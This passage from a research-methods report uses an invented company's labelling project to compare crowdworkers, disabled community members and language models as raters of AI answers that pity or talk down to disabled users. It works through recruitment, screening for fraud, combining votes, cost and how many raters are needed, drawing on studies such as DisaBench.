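| Republicans on Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Democrats on Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Asking outsiders for a prediction made almost no difference on general comments. On abortion comments, their predictions were worse than their own opinions in all six rows. Independents agreed with Republicans fairly often about these comments but didn't expect to. On gun comments, every figure was close to zero.

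Agreement among the outsiders did not show that they were accurate. When Independents and Republicans predicted which abortion comments would offend Democrats, their agreement with each other was 0.57, the highest between any two sets of labels in the study. Their agreement with the Democrats' own labels was 0.00 and −0.05. A company that looked only at agreement among its raters would have picked these labels as the most reliable.

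The result is less discouraging for the invented company for two reasons. With roughly six or seven raters from each group, a group's own majority label is noisy, which limits how well anyone could predict it. Political opponents may also be unusually bad at imagining each other's views, while many crowdworkers have a disabled friend or relative. In the emotion study by Li and colleagues, the emotions that out-group raters named were right about as often as those that in-group raters named.

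Vicarious rating also invites stereotypes, because a rater asked what disabled people think may assume that they must think something different. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) guards against this in its instructions for language models. The model first has to state what norm would make a post offensive and whose norm it is, and estimate how a broad pool of raters would split. It then predicts whether a particular group would find the post more or less offensive, and "no difference" is the correct answer whenever the group reads the post like everyone else. The company could give human raters the same instructions. But vicarious rating leaves no written rule for members to correct, so it seems better suited to finding cases for the organisation to discuss than to producing the final labels.

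### Language models as rule-following raters

A language model can also apply the written rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in 2025, takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. When the organisation amends its rule, the company can have a model relabel all 2,000 answers without retraining anyone.

Most evidence of how well models match community members is indirect. In one *CommunityBench* test, a majority vote of three models picked the same winning answer as hired raters 97% of the time and recognised 90% of the ties. But the raters were outsiders who worked from the same kind of written profile as the models, and GPT-4o had written the profiles from Reddit posts. The result shows that models can replace hired readers of a profile, but not that either group understood the community.

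In another test, 17 models read a community's profile and tried to pick the reply its members had most favoured, as estimated from votes. They were right 30% to 40% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 25%, since there were four options on average. The tasks differ, so the gap between 97% and 40% isn't a direct measure of what the models missed, and votes are an imperfect record of a community's norms. But only this second test used members' behaviour as the standard. Models did better when they read the community's conversations instead of a summary, which suggests the summary had left out something important. They did worse on small communities. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date.

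Studies of moderation support this. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), which extracts unwritten moderation criteria from Reddit communities, reports that models like ChatGPT enforced written rules with only moderate accuracy and struggled with community-specific rules that went beyond common ones against incivility and hate speech. *The Gray Area* found that, in cases moderators had disputed, agreement between models and moderators depended on the community and the complexity of the text, and was more consistent for removals than for approvals. If the same were true of the pity rule, a model would be less dependable on answers that members would allow.

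The choice of model matters too. Oesterling and colleagues had five models from two families label answers about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models gave different labels to 10% to 20% of the answers. At that rate, switching models would change 200 to 400 of the invented company's labels. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, so a full written rule might reduce the disagreement, as it did for Röttger's human raters.

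Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to this use of models for reasons that would still apply if the models were more accurate. A community's moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and change their rules as its norms change. If a model applies the rules, members lose practice in applying them and may start rewording them to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, and that people should be able to contest the results.

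They offer an argument but no measurements, and parts of it apply less to labelling training data than to live moderation, where a wrong decision silences someone immediately. Rewriting isn't unique to models either, since the organisation had to make its pity rule longer and more mechanical for human crowdworkers. The loss of practice is a more serious concern for the invented company. Members who never apply their own rule may not notice when it no longer matches their views. Having them label a fresh sample whenever the rule or the model changes would restore some of that practice.

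## Recruiting community members and collecting their labels

The invented company plans to check crowdworkers' labels against labels from community members. So far it has assumed that 40 volunteers from one organisation can supply the members' labels. It still has to decide who counts as a member, what to ask members, and what to do when they disagree.

### Deciding who is affected

"Disabled people" is too broad a category for some of the 2,000 answers. A wheelchair user may know little more than a crowdworker about how an answer on screen readers sounds to a blind person. The category may also be too narrow. A mother who fills in benefit forms for her disabled son uses the assistant too, and the company has to decide whether to count her view of what is pitying.

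*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a questionnaire for teams that build labelled datasets, suggests starting with the people the finished system will affect. It points out that relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. In its worked example, a team that needs labels for toxic tweets selects people by gender and age, and requires them to have experienced online harassment.

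Whom a study recruits can change its result. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, asked 216 people to rate live TV captions. Participants had to use captions regularly but did not have to be deaf, and 13% were hearing. Deaf participants minded delayed captions less than hard-of-hearing and hearing participants did, so the study would have found a smaller effect of delay if it had recruited only deaf people.

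### Organisations, panels and the people who don't volunteer

The company can recruit through community organisations or through a panel such as Prolific. Panel members have already answered questions about themselves, so the company can invite everyone who ticked "disabled". A panel is quicker and reaches people who have never joined an organisation. An organisation can reach people who don't do online surveys and explain the project to them in person.

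Neither community organisations nor online panels are likely to produce a representative group. Thompson and colleagues worked with deaf organisations and travelled to community events, including some for older people, but 77% of their participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and White people were over-represented. A panel's membership can also change quickly. After a video brought in a wave of new members, Prolific offered in *We recently went viral on TikTok* to refund its fees for studies in which fewer than a quarter of the participants were male.

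Weighting can correct some of the mismatch between volunteers and users. Suppose 32 of the 40 volunteers have jobs and 8 don't, but half of the assistant's users are out of work. The assistant suggests that a user "think about getting back to work", and 12 of the volunteers with jobs and 6 of those without object. That is 45% of the volunteers, but giving the two groups equal weight, to match the users, raises the figure to about 56%.

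unweighted share = 18/40 = 45%

weighted share = 0.5 × 12/32 + 0.5 × 6/8 = 56%

The weighting turns a minority into a majority, but it relies heavily on eight people. If one of them changed their mind, the weighted share would move by six percentage points. Weighting also can't help with groups that have no members in the pool. To include those groups, the company has to recruit again through a different organisation.

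### Checking membership without demanding proof

If the company pays members for labels, other people have a reason to claim membership. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how often Mechanical Turk workers misrepresent themselves to get into paid studies. They first asked roughly 1,000 US workers about themselves when nothing depended on the answers. Later they offered the same workers paid studies with an entry requirement, and counted how many participants had changed their earlier answer to qualify.

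| Requirement | Workers who met it at first | Paid participants who changed their answer to qualify | Changed their answer when there was no requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |

The last column suggests that forgetfulness explains little of this. False claims were most common for the rarest trait, although people may also find it easier to lie about a kayak than about their sex. Rarity causes trouble even when nearly everyone is honest. If 5% of a panel use wheelchairs and only 5% of the others falsely say they do, then

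impostors' share of those accepted = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05) = 49%

*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) found that impostors can make up a large proportion of responses when researchers recruit from rare populations.

People outside Mechanical Turk also lie about their eligibility for paid surveys. Penn Medicine reports an experiment in which up to 23% of respondents did so. According to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the sample was nationally representative and the lies had no visible effect on later answers. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues, however, found some differences, for instance in the brands of pet food that people said they bought. Even if a false claim of membership didn't affect later answers, it would be a problem for the company, which would record an outsider's label as a member's.

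Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about the required trait in an earlier survey, among other questions, so that nobody knows which answer leads to paid work. Using answers a panel has already stored partly hides this too, but those answers may be out of date. *Determining the Relationship Between People’s Explicit and Implicit Preferences* notes that some Prolific participants may have answered the screening questions several years before a given study. Prolific also checks identity documents against a live video selfie, which confirms who someone is but not whether they are disabled.

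A genuine member might also let a language model do the labeling. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for using a language model. The samples are small, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason to avoid Mechanical Turk for this work.

Stricter checks can exclude the people the company wants. *Flagged for Fraud* lists suspicious behaviour in online interviews, including keeping the camera off and pausing unusually before answers, and acknowledges that genuine participants do some of these things too. Someone who speaks through a communication device will pause before every answer. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's use of AI, gave participants who speak this way separate sessions with extra time. In *I fit the category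 of the box*, a study of autistic women and gender-diverse people, the researchers excluded 3 of 25 participants as scammers, partly because their answers were brief and vague. The exclusions may have been right, but some autistic people also give brief answers to a stranger's questions.

Thompson and colleagues used a lighter check. People who signed up online had a five-minute video call, in their choice of sign language or speech, and the researchers kept none of the identity details. People they had met at community events could skip the call. The invented company could let the organisation vouch for its own members, so the company never sees a diagnosis. But the organisation would then decide who counts as disabled for the project, which is another reason to recruit through more than one organisation.

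### A member's own view or the community's

The company can ask a member "Does this answer talk down to you?" or "Would disabled people generally find that this answer talks down to them?" A disabled man who enjoys being called inspiring may answer no to the first and yes to the second. If the instructions don't say which question is meant, some members will answer the first and others the second, and the company won't be able to tell whether members disagree or just read the question differently.

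The first question gives descriptive labels. The second gives vicarious ratings, in which members predict how others in their own group would rate. Members probably predict each other better than outsiders do, but they can still be wrong, especially if the loudest members have strong opinions. The company can test this by asking members both questions about a small batch. If 30% of members object to an answer but the average member expects 70% to object, the company shouldn't use members' predictions as a substitute for their views.

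With a written rule, the company can ask members a third question, whether the answer breaks the rule. It needs their responses to check the crowdworkers' labels, because crowdworkers are answering the same question. The company also needs members' own views to find out whether the rule still matches what they think.

### DisaBench: when disabled raters disagree

The published project closest to the invented company's is Microsoft's *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models harm disabled users. The team first recruited more than 100 disabled people through a disability employee network and held five one-hour online workshops, where participants described failures they had met when using AI. The team combined these with findings from its red teamers (people who test models by trying to provoke bad answers), and refined the list in five working sessions.

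The team ended up with twelve categories of harm, including one for pity and glorification. A category stayed only if disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful and the team had seen the harm in models' answers. Contributors could therefore effectively veto a category, but they couldn't add one for a harm that nobody had yet observed.

The team then wrote 175 prompts, such as "I'm blind, how do I cook a fried egg?", and collected an answer to each from three models, giving 525 prompt–answer pairs. Two of four raters with experience of disability labelled each pair as harmful or safe. Their agreement had a mean kappa of 0.31 (range 0.10 to 0.72).

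For pity, kappa was 0.09. Kim and colleagues infer from this that disabled people disagree about pity, since the same guidelines produced much better agreement on physical harm. That is plausible, but the pity category had only 11 prompts, which made 33 pairs. If raters flagged those pairs about as often as the rest, kappa's standard error would be roughly 0.2, so pity may not be harder to agree on than the average category. The low agreement is still a problem for the invented company, because its whole rule is about pity.

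The two raters disagreed on 143 pairs. A fifth rater, who had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability, settled all of them, labeling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The final results depend heavily on these decisions.

| How to settle a disputed pair | Pairs labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| Both raters must object | 67 (13%) |
| The fifth rater decides | 124 (24%) |
| One objection is enough | 210 (40%) |

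So 46% of the harmful labels (57 of 124) result from one person's decisions. This person, who does not have a disability, also called 86 pairs safe, overruling a disabled rater's objection in each. Although disabled people could veto the categories, the project let this person make the final decision on individual answers.

Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the harm, and they treat this as evidence that lived experience matters. On each disputed pair, exactly one of the two original raters had said "harmful", so those raters flagged half overall, while the fifth rater flagged 40%. This is weak evidence, because one person could easily be that much more lenient for reasons unrelated to disability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single adjudicator is a limitation and recommend using several.

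DisaBench also tested two automatic classifiers, which caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary toxicity filters. But no crowdworkers labelled the same pairs, with or without the team's guidelines, so the study can't show whether disabled raters catch more harmful answers than trained outsiders would.

The four raters weren't insiders on every pair either. Their experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. No author had direct experience of being deaf or hard of hearing, although the test covers hearing and speech. Each rater scored prompts as most harmful in the categories closest to their own disability. All three authors were raters, so people who helped define the harms also judged whether they had occurred.

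The invented company could send disputes to a small panel of members and include someone with the disability in question whenever possible. If it wants a red teamer's advice, the red teamer can explain what the model did but not vote.

### Why membership alone doesn't give a gold label

Like disabled people, members of other communities disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked people to judge tweets and other posts containing slurs that some members of their own community have reclaimed, meaning they use the word among themselves with pride or affection. Each of the three slurs had 100 posts. Raters answered up to seven questions about each post, including whether a moderation system should report it if the writer belonged to the group, and whether it should if the writer didn't. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

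| Slur against | Overall | Report if the writer is a member | Report if the writer is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and queer people | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Black people | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Women | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Even the best of these scores is far too low for one member's label to represent the others'. Nearly all the Black raters may have agreed that they would report nearly every post in which an outsider used the slur, even though their negative score suggests they agreed no better than chance. The correction for chance lowers the score when one answer is rare.

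Interviews with seven of the raters help explain the rest. One trans interviewee regarded the anti-gay slur as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed, and so didn't feel entitled to use it. That person belongs to the LGBTQIA+ community but is an outsider to this norm. Others had grown up in countries where the words had different meanings. Raters also lacked context. Two of them gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one recognised a possible reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

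Differing norms account for only part of this disagreement. The researchers didn't train the raters because they assumed that people in the field already understood the importance of careful labels, and many raters found the question about types of reclamation hard to answer. A practice round might have raised the scores, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

Recruitment also limited the study. The researchers advertised through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work on AI, and they don't claim that the results generalise. They hoped for 15 raters per slur, but only 21 of the 54 people who signed up completed the task. The sign-up form also excluded anyone who wasn't comfortable with the material, so the people most hurt by these words were probably the least likely to label them. Black people, women and queer people outside the AI field might disagree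 with each other even more than this group did, since their education and work are more varied.

A member's label is evidence of what one member thinks. It becomes a gold label only if someone decides that it is correct, and shared identity doesn't give any individual the authority to do that. An organised community can decide through its own procedures, and the result is a gold label for the rule. For members' own views, the closest equivalent to a gold label is the full distribution of their answers.

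### Whether preparation changes the labels

Even a member with relevant experience may not think of it while labeling a list of posts. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a short conversation before labeling makes a difference. The study recruited 104 people through Prolific, using its screening questions to select 52 with direct experience of the topic and 52 without. Each person rated ten posts on immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), for a total of 1,040 labels.

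Before labelling, 60 participants read a short scenario, for example about a town meeting on housing for migrants, and answered up to five questions from a language model about their own lives. The model then turned their answers into a first-person story, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 participants labelled the posts without this preparation.

Recruiting people for their experience made the posts feel more relevant to them but did not change their harm ratings (p = 0.61). The preparatory conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12, but raters agreed less about which posts were harmful (alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066).

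Experience may still matter despite the null result for screening, because an average can stay the same while members and outsiders disagree about individual posts, as Goyal's three pools did. The screening was also crude. For the posts on gender, the "experienced" group included any woman and anyone who wasn't heterosexual, and the comparison group was heterosexual men. Seven of the 52 people recruited as lacking experience later said that they had it, including five of the 12 who rated posts on religion. Screening by tick-box can therefore miss real members as well as admit people who aren't members.

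Munir and colleagues warn that the effect of the conversation may be smaller elsewhere. They used invented posts and kept only those that people seemed likely to read differently depending on their background, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary set of posts would produce.

They also raise the possibility of a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers want and supply it. Someone who has just answered questions about belonging may conclude that they are supposed to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that this should have pulled the ratings together, whereas the ratings spread out. That reply is only partly convincing, since some people may act on their guess while others ignore it. Agreement also rose slightly on immigration, the topic for more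 than half of the participants. On the six posts purely about gender, the average rating hardly moved while the ratings became much more varied. This is better evidence for their view, though only 24 people rated those posts.

The language model may have influenced people too. The researchers checked 12 of its stories against the conversations and found that five contained something the participant's words didn't support.

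Nobody knows which set of ratings was more accurate, because the experiment had no standard to compare them with. The invented company could give half its members a simpler version of the preparation, such as asking them to recall a time when someone pitied them, and compare the two groups' labels. It shouldn't choose the version that produces the labels it prefers. Munir and colleagues point out that someone could use such a method to manufacture a result.

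### Combining members' votes

Suppose a user tells the assistant that she is learning to use a white cane, and it replies, "Well done for sticking with it!" Nine members judge the reply, and four find it condescending, including all three of the group's blind members.

By majority vote, the label is "fine". If the company trains on the share of objections instead, the target is 4/9, or 0.44. For a share q and a predicted probability p, the usual training penalty is

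penalty = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, so a well-trained classifier would give similar replies a score of about 0.44. The company's threshold is 0.8, so the assistant would still send them, just as it would after a majority vote. The threshold determines how many objections are enough to stop a reply, so the company should let the organisation choose it.

Neither method records that all three blind members objected and only one of the other six did. The company can see this only if it keeps the individual votes and whatever the members are willing to say about their relevant experience.

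The nine could also discuss the reply. A blind member might explain that she had no choice about learning to use a cane, and that people praise her for it in the voice they use with children. If she persuades two others, six of the nine will object, and the organisation can add a sentence about such praise to its rule. That sentence will then apply to every similar answer, unlike a vote on one reply.

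The two may have changed their votes during the discussion because they understood something new, or because they didn't want to argue with a blind person about canes. The company can reduce the pressure to agree by collecting private votes before and after the discussion and keeping both sets. Discussion also takes everybody's time, so it makes sense only for answers that split the group or raise a new question.

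*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three ways of training a small model on split votes. It uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. One model learned from the majority vote, and another from the share of votes each label received. The third learned each rater's habits separately and then averaged the predictions.

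| Training method | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Shares | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Separate raters | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

No method did well on disputed posts, and the model trained on majority votes was the most confident when it was wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that projects have to address the problem earlier, when they design the labels and choose the raters. Their figures only partly support that. Accuracy requires one correct label per post, which a disputed post lacks, so the test gives no credit to a model that reproduces the split among raters. With three raters, the shares are also very rough estimates of how a larger group would label the posts. The confidence result is more useful to the company, because a classifier can pass its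 low-confidence answers to a person.

### Documenting the pool

Anyone who later uses the labels needs to know whose views they reflect. CrowdWorkSheets lists questions for each stage, from wording the task to releasing the data. The invented company might answer five of them as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whose perspectives did you seek out, and how? | Disabled adults who travel or claim benefits, through two organisations and a panel |
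| Does the pool include the people the system will affect? | Partly: nobody with a learning disability, and few people out of work |
| What exactly did you ask raters? | "Does this answer talk down to you?", followed by whether it breaks the written rule |
| How do individual answers become final labels? | A panel of five members settles splits, and we keep every vote |
| Can raters withdraw their labels later? | Yes, until we train the classifier |

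A company will be most tempted to leave the second answer vague, but that answer is the most useful to a reader because it shows where the labels are weakest and whom to recruit next.

Documentation can also reveal who individual labellers are. In a pool of 40, everyone in the organisation may recognise the person described as "a deaf man over 70". Thompson and colleagues published their participants' ratings but kept the demographic details under controlled access for this reason, and Kim and colleagues decided not to release individual labels. The company can publish totals for the whole pool and let the organisation inspect the rest.

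Díaz and colleagues also warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project gathers data from marginalised people without enough concern for how others will use it. Labels used to train an assistant not to pity disabled people could also help someone build a filter that detects disabled users. Before members start labelling, the company and the organisation should agree on what else the company may do with the labels.

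## How many raters are needed and what they cost

The invented company plans to collect five ratings for each of its 2,000 answers. If each rating takes two minutes, including the time to read the user's message, the work comes to

2,000 × 5 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours

If the 40 members split the work evenly, each would do 250 ratings, which would take 8.3 hours. Crowdworkers would take about as long, so the difference in cost depends on each group's hourly pay and on how many ratings the company needs from each.

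### What other projects paid

Four of the projects described earlier have published their pay.

| Project | Who got the money | Pay | Work per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suvarna and colleagues | 828 in-group and out-group raters from a US panel | At least $16 an hour | About 49 ratings in 25 to 28 minutes |
| *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* | 21 members of the communities concerned | $45 for the whole task | 100 posts with up to seven questions each |
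| Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 raters in five countries | $28 to $90 an hour | A median of 67 choices among four answers |
| *CommunityBench* | 3 outsiders who checked the judgements of language models | About $15 an hour | Not published |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues set their rates by country and education, so the threefold range doesn't reflect community membership. Their raters also wrote many of the prompts. The CommunityBench figure includes no pay for community members, because their preferences came from Reddit votes.

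The ratings in the first row cost about 14 cents each, if 25 to 28 minutes covers all of a rater's work. At their pace of about 32 seconds per rating, the company would need 90 hours instead of 333. But those raters judged short posts, while the company's raters have to read a request and a full answer, so the company should time a pilot before it sets a budget. The slur study paid 45 cents per post, which comes to $16 an hour for someone who finished all 100 posts in 2.8 hours and less for anyone slower.

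*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that preference comparisons cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained raters did the work over about nine months, taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair.

None of these projects reports paying members more than outsiders for the same work, and Suvarna and colleagues set the same minimum pay for both groups. If members cost more, the main reason is probably the work of finding and keeping them.

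### Costs that an hourly rate leaves out

The sign-up form for the slur study was open from October 2024 to April 2025 and received 54 responses. Five people used the form to decline the labeling work, eight more dropped out when the researchers emailed them, and 20 of the remaining 41 never finished. At that rate, the company would need about 103 sign-ups for 40 people to finish. If its 40 volunteers are at the same stage as those 41, only about 20 will finish, and each will have to work more than 16 hours to cover all the ratings.

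People who finish may still skip questions. In the same study, raters left 12% of the required answers blank for the slur against women, compared with 4% and under 1% for the other two. A project can also pay for ratings it later discards. Aroyo and colleagues checked the quality of their raters' work only after everyone had finished, so excluding 19 of the 123 people in DICES-350 meant discarding 6,650 ratings, or 15% of the total.

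Using crowdworkers has extra costs because members have to write the rule and check the results. Suppose a crowdworker costs $16 an hour and a member costs $48 an hour, with the member's figure including recruitment, support and dropout. Both figures are invented, like the hours in the table.

| Item | Members judge | Crowdworkers apply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours of labelling | $16,000 | $5,333 |
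| One hour of training for each of 40 raters | $1,920 | $640 |
| 50 hours for members to write the rule and decide borderline cases | – | $2,400 |
| 33 hours for members to check 200 answers, with five ratings each | – | $1,600 |
| Total | $17,920 | $9,973 |

Community members cost three times as much per hour as crowdworkers, but hiring them makes the whole project only 1.8 times as expensive. With 20,000 answers and the same fixed costs, the ratio would be 2.8. So a small project saves less by hiring crowdworkers than the hourly rates suggest. The table omits the time of the company's own staff, who have to answer questions and arrange payments either way.

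### When a few members beat a larger crowd

Suppose the company wants to know how pitying the whole community would find one answer, on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. It can ask n members. Members differ, and the standard deviation of their ratings is σ. If the company draws them at random, the expected squared error of their average is

members' error = σ²/n

The same money buys k times as many crowdworkers. Their average contains less noise, but suppose that crowdworkers as a group rate the answer b points too low, because many of them read the remark as warmth. Adding more crowdworkers doesn't reduce that gap, so

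crowdworkers' error = b² + σ²/(kn)

The two errors are equal when

n = (1 − 1/k) × σ²/b²

With σ = 1.2, b = 0.4 and k = 3, 6 members are as accurate as 18 crowdworkers and cost the same. Members are more accurate on a larger budget, and crowdworkers are more accurate on a smaller one.

| Members | Crowdworkers for the same money | Members' squared error | Crowdworkers' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
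| 3 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 120 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The company plans to use five members per answer, which is just below the break-even point, so 15 crowdworkers would do slightly better on a single answer.

However cheap crowdworkers are, the break-even point can't rise above σ²/b², which is 9 here, so nine members would beat even a million crowdworkers. The same limit applies to a language model that labels for almost nothing, if its ratings are also off by 0.4 points. If members cost no more than crowdworkers (k = 1), the break-even point is zero, and members are the better choice whenever the crowd has any gap at all.

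The result is most sensitive to the gap, b. If the gap were 0.2 points, the break-even point would be 24 members, and if it were 0.8, two members would be enough. The values used here are no more than plausible. The gap is a third of a standard deviation, close to the 0.30 that Sap and colleagues found between Black and White raters of anti-Black posts. The value used for σ may be too high. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a distribution to the spread of five-point toxicity ratings for individual comments. If they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, as their figures suggest, the typical standard deviation was about 0.8 points. With that value, three members would be enough to beat nine crowdworkers.

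The derivation also depends on several assumptions:

- The community's average is the right target. A company that wants to know how opinion is spread needs many more members.
- Members are a random sample. If volunteers are themselves off by 0.2 points in the same sense, the break-even point rises from 6 to 8, and if they are off by 0.4, members never win.
- Both groups are equally noisy. A detailed rule should make crowdworkers more consistent, and if it halves their standard deviation, the break-even point rises to just over 8.
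- Each rating is independent of the others, which is false when the same people label many answers.

A good rule might also shrink b, which would help crowdworkers far more than extra consistency would.

### Why training on many answers favours members

A classifier learns patterns, such as praise for doing something ordinary, from all the answers that contain them. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 answers contain such praise, and crowdworkers underrate all of them by 0.4 points. Five member ratings per answer give 500 ratings of the pattern, and the noise in their average falls to 1.44/500, or about 0.003. The same money would buy 1,500 crowdworker ratings and reduce the noise to about 0.001, but their squared error would still be about 0.161 because they all share the 0.4-point gap.

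The break-even point is still six member ratings, but they can now be spread over all the answers that show the pattern. So five members per answer, which were slightly too few to judge one answer well, are plenty for training on a hundred similar answers.

This advantage depends on crowdworkers misjudging particular kinds of answer. If they rated every answer 0.4 points too low, the company could correct for it by lowering its threshold. Errors with no pattern, too harsh on some answers and too lenient on others, would average out. But if crowdworkers recognised insults and missed praise, the classifier would learn the same error.

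Members' errors don't all average out either, because some members are stricter than others on every answer. Suppose this personal leaning has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which would account for a quarter of the variance in the example. If two members gave all 500 ratings, their squared error would be about 0.18, larger than that of a crowd of 120 people. With 40 members it would be about 0.01. The pay is the same in both cases because the number of ratings is the same, so the company should spread the work over as many members as it can.

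Experiments with other kinds of labels have found a similar trade-off between price and quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) set the price of an accurate label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, then trained models on different mixtures. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best above $1,024. These thresholds won't apply to the company's case, because the prices were arbitrary and the five tasks had correct answers, unlike a judgement about pity.

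*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared preference data from people and from language models at the same cost. The synthetic data did well at a small fraction of the price but soon stopped improving. Human data needed more than ten times the budget to match it on helpfulness, and never caught up on summarisation within the budgets tested. A company with little money could reasonably start with synthetic labels, though models have already learned more about general helpfulness than about anything else, and a norm that most people miss is a harder test of those labels.

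Buying more labels without checking them may achieve very little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set made almost no difference. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of percent of the final pool, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to their work.

### How many raters it takes to detect the gap

The company doesn't know b, and measuring it on one answer takes far more people than the break-even point suggests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

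n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/b²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a 0.4-point gap with σ = 1.2, the formula gives about 141 members and 141 crowdworkers. Six members are enough to match the crowd's accuracy at the same cost, but too few to show that the crowd was wrong. With 40 people in each group, the company could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.75 points or more on a single answer.

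The company can do better by averaging over many answers. Suppose a group of 40 members and a group of 40 crowdworkers each supply 1,000 ratings of the same 200 answers. With the personal leanings assumed above, the smallest average gap between the groups that the company could reliably detect is about 0.4 points. It would be 0.15 if every rating were independent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 40 people in each group, so asking them to rate another 200 answers would barely help.

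An average over all 200 answers can also hide the problem, because a crowd that is wrong only about praise will have a small average gap. The company should compare the groups separately on the kinds of answer that most worry the organisation.

### More answers or more ratings per answer

Recent research on dividing a fixed number of ratings mostly concerns test sets, which developers use to decide which of two models is better. Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated a large pool of raters and two models, one that responded just as the raters did and one that was a slightly distorted copy. They then counted how many ratings a statistical test needed to show that the first model was better.

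Five to ten ratings per item often weren't enough. A test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item when each model was scored by how far its average rating was from the human raters' average. When the score only counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, it was better to have more items and fewer raters.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports similar simulations for categorical labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, 1,000 ratings in total or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks*, by two of the same researchers (Korn and Welty, 2026), recommends that developers generally add items if they only want to match the majority's verdict, and add raters if they want to capture the range of opinion.

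The figure of 1,000 is easy to misuse because the number of ratings needed depends heavily on how different the two models are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows this for DICES-350.

| What the test compares | 30% of one model's responses randomly altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of raters' labels | 1,000 ratings | 2,500 ratings |
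| The majority label | 5,000 ratings | Not detected even with 50,000 |

They also corrected the earlier simulations' assumption that every rating came from a different person. In a dataset of toxic comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20, accounting for repeat raters raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels from 500 to 2,500. The dataset has only five raters per comment, so its results for larger panels reuse the same few people's ratings. But the correction is relevant to the company because its members would rate 250 answers each.

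For training data, the advice tends to favour labelling more items over collecting more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin and others which suggests that labelling a new item once is worth more than relabelling an old one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a newer result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours new items, but only when the budget is large enough and under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. A company still needs several ratings per item when it wants to learn how members are split.

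The company needs both training data and a test set, so it could have 23 members rate each of 200 test answers and collect three ratings for each of the other 1,800. That is probably a better use of its 10,000 ratings than collecting five for every answer.

200 × 23 + 1,800 × 3 = 10,000

The work still takes 333 hours. The test answers would show fairly well how members are divided, and the training answers would still cover many different situations.

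Another option is to pay for more raters on the answers that divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends this and tests whether a model can predict from the text alone which answers those will be. The predictions correlated moderately with the real spread of ratings, but the model often underestimated disagreement where raters took opposite sides, which is where extra raters are most needed.

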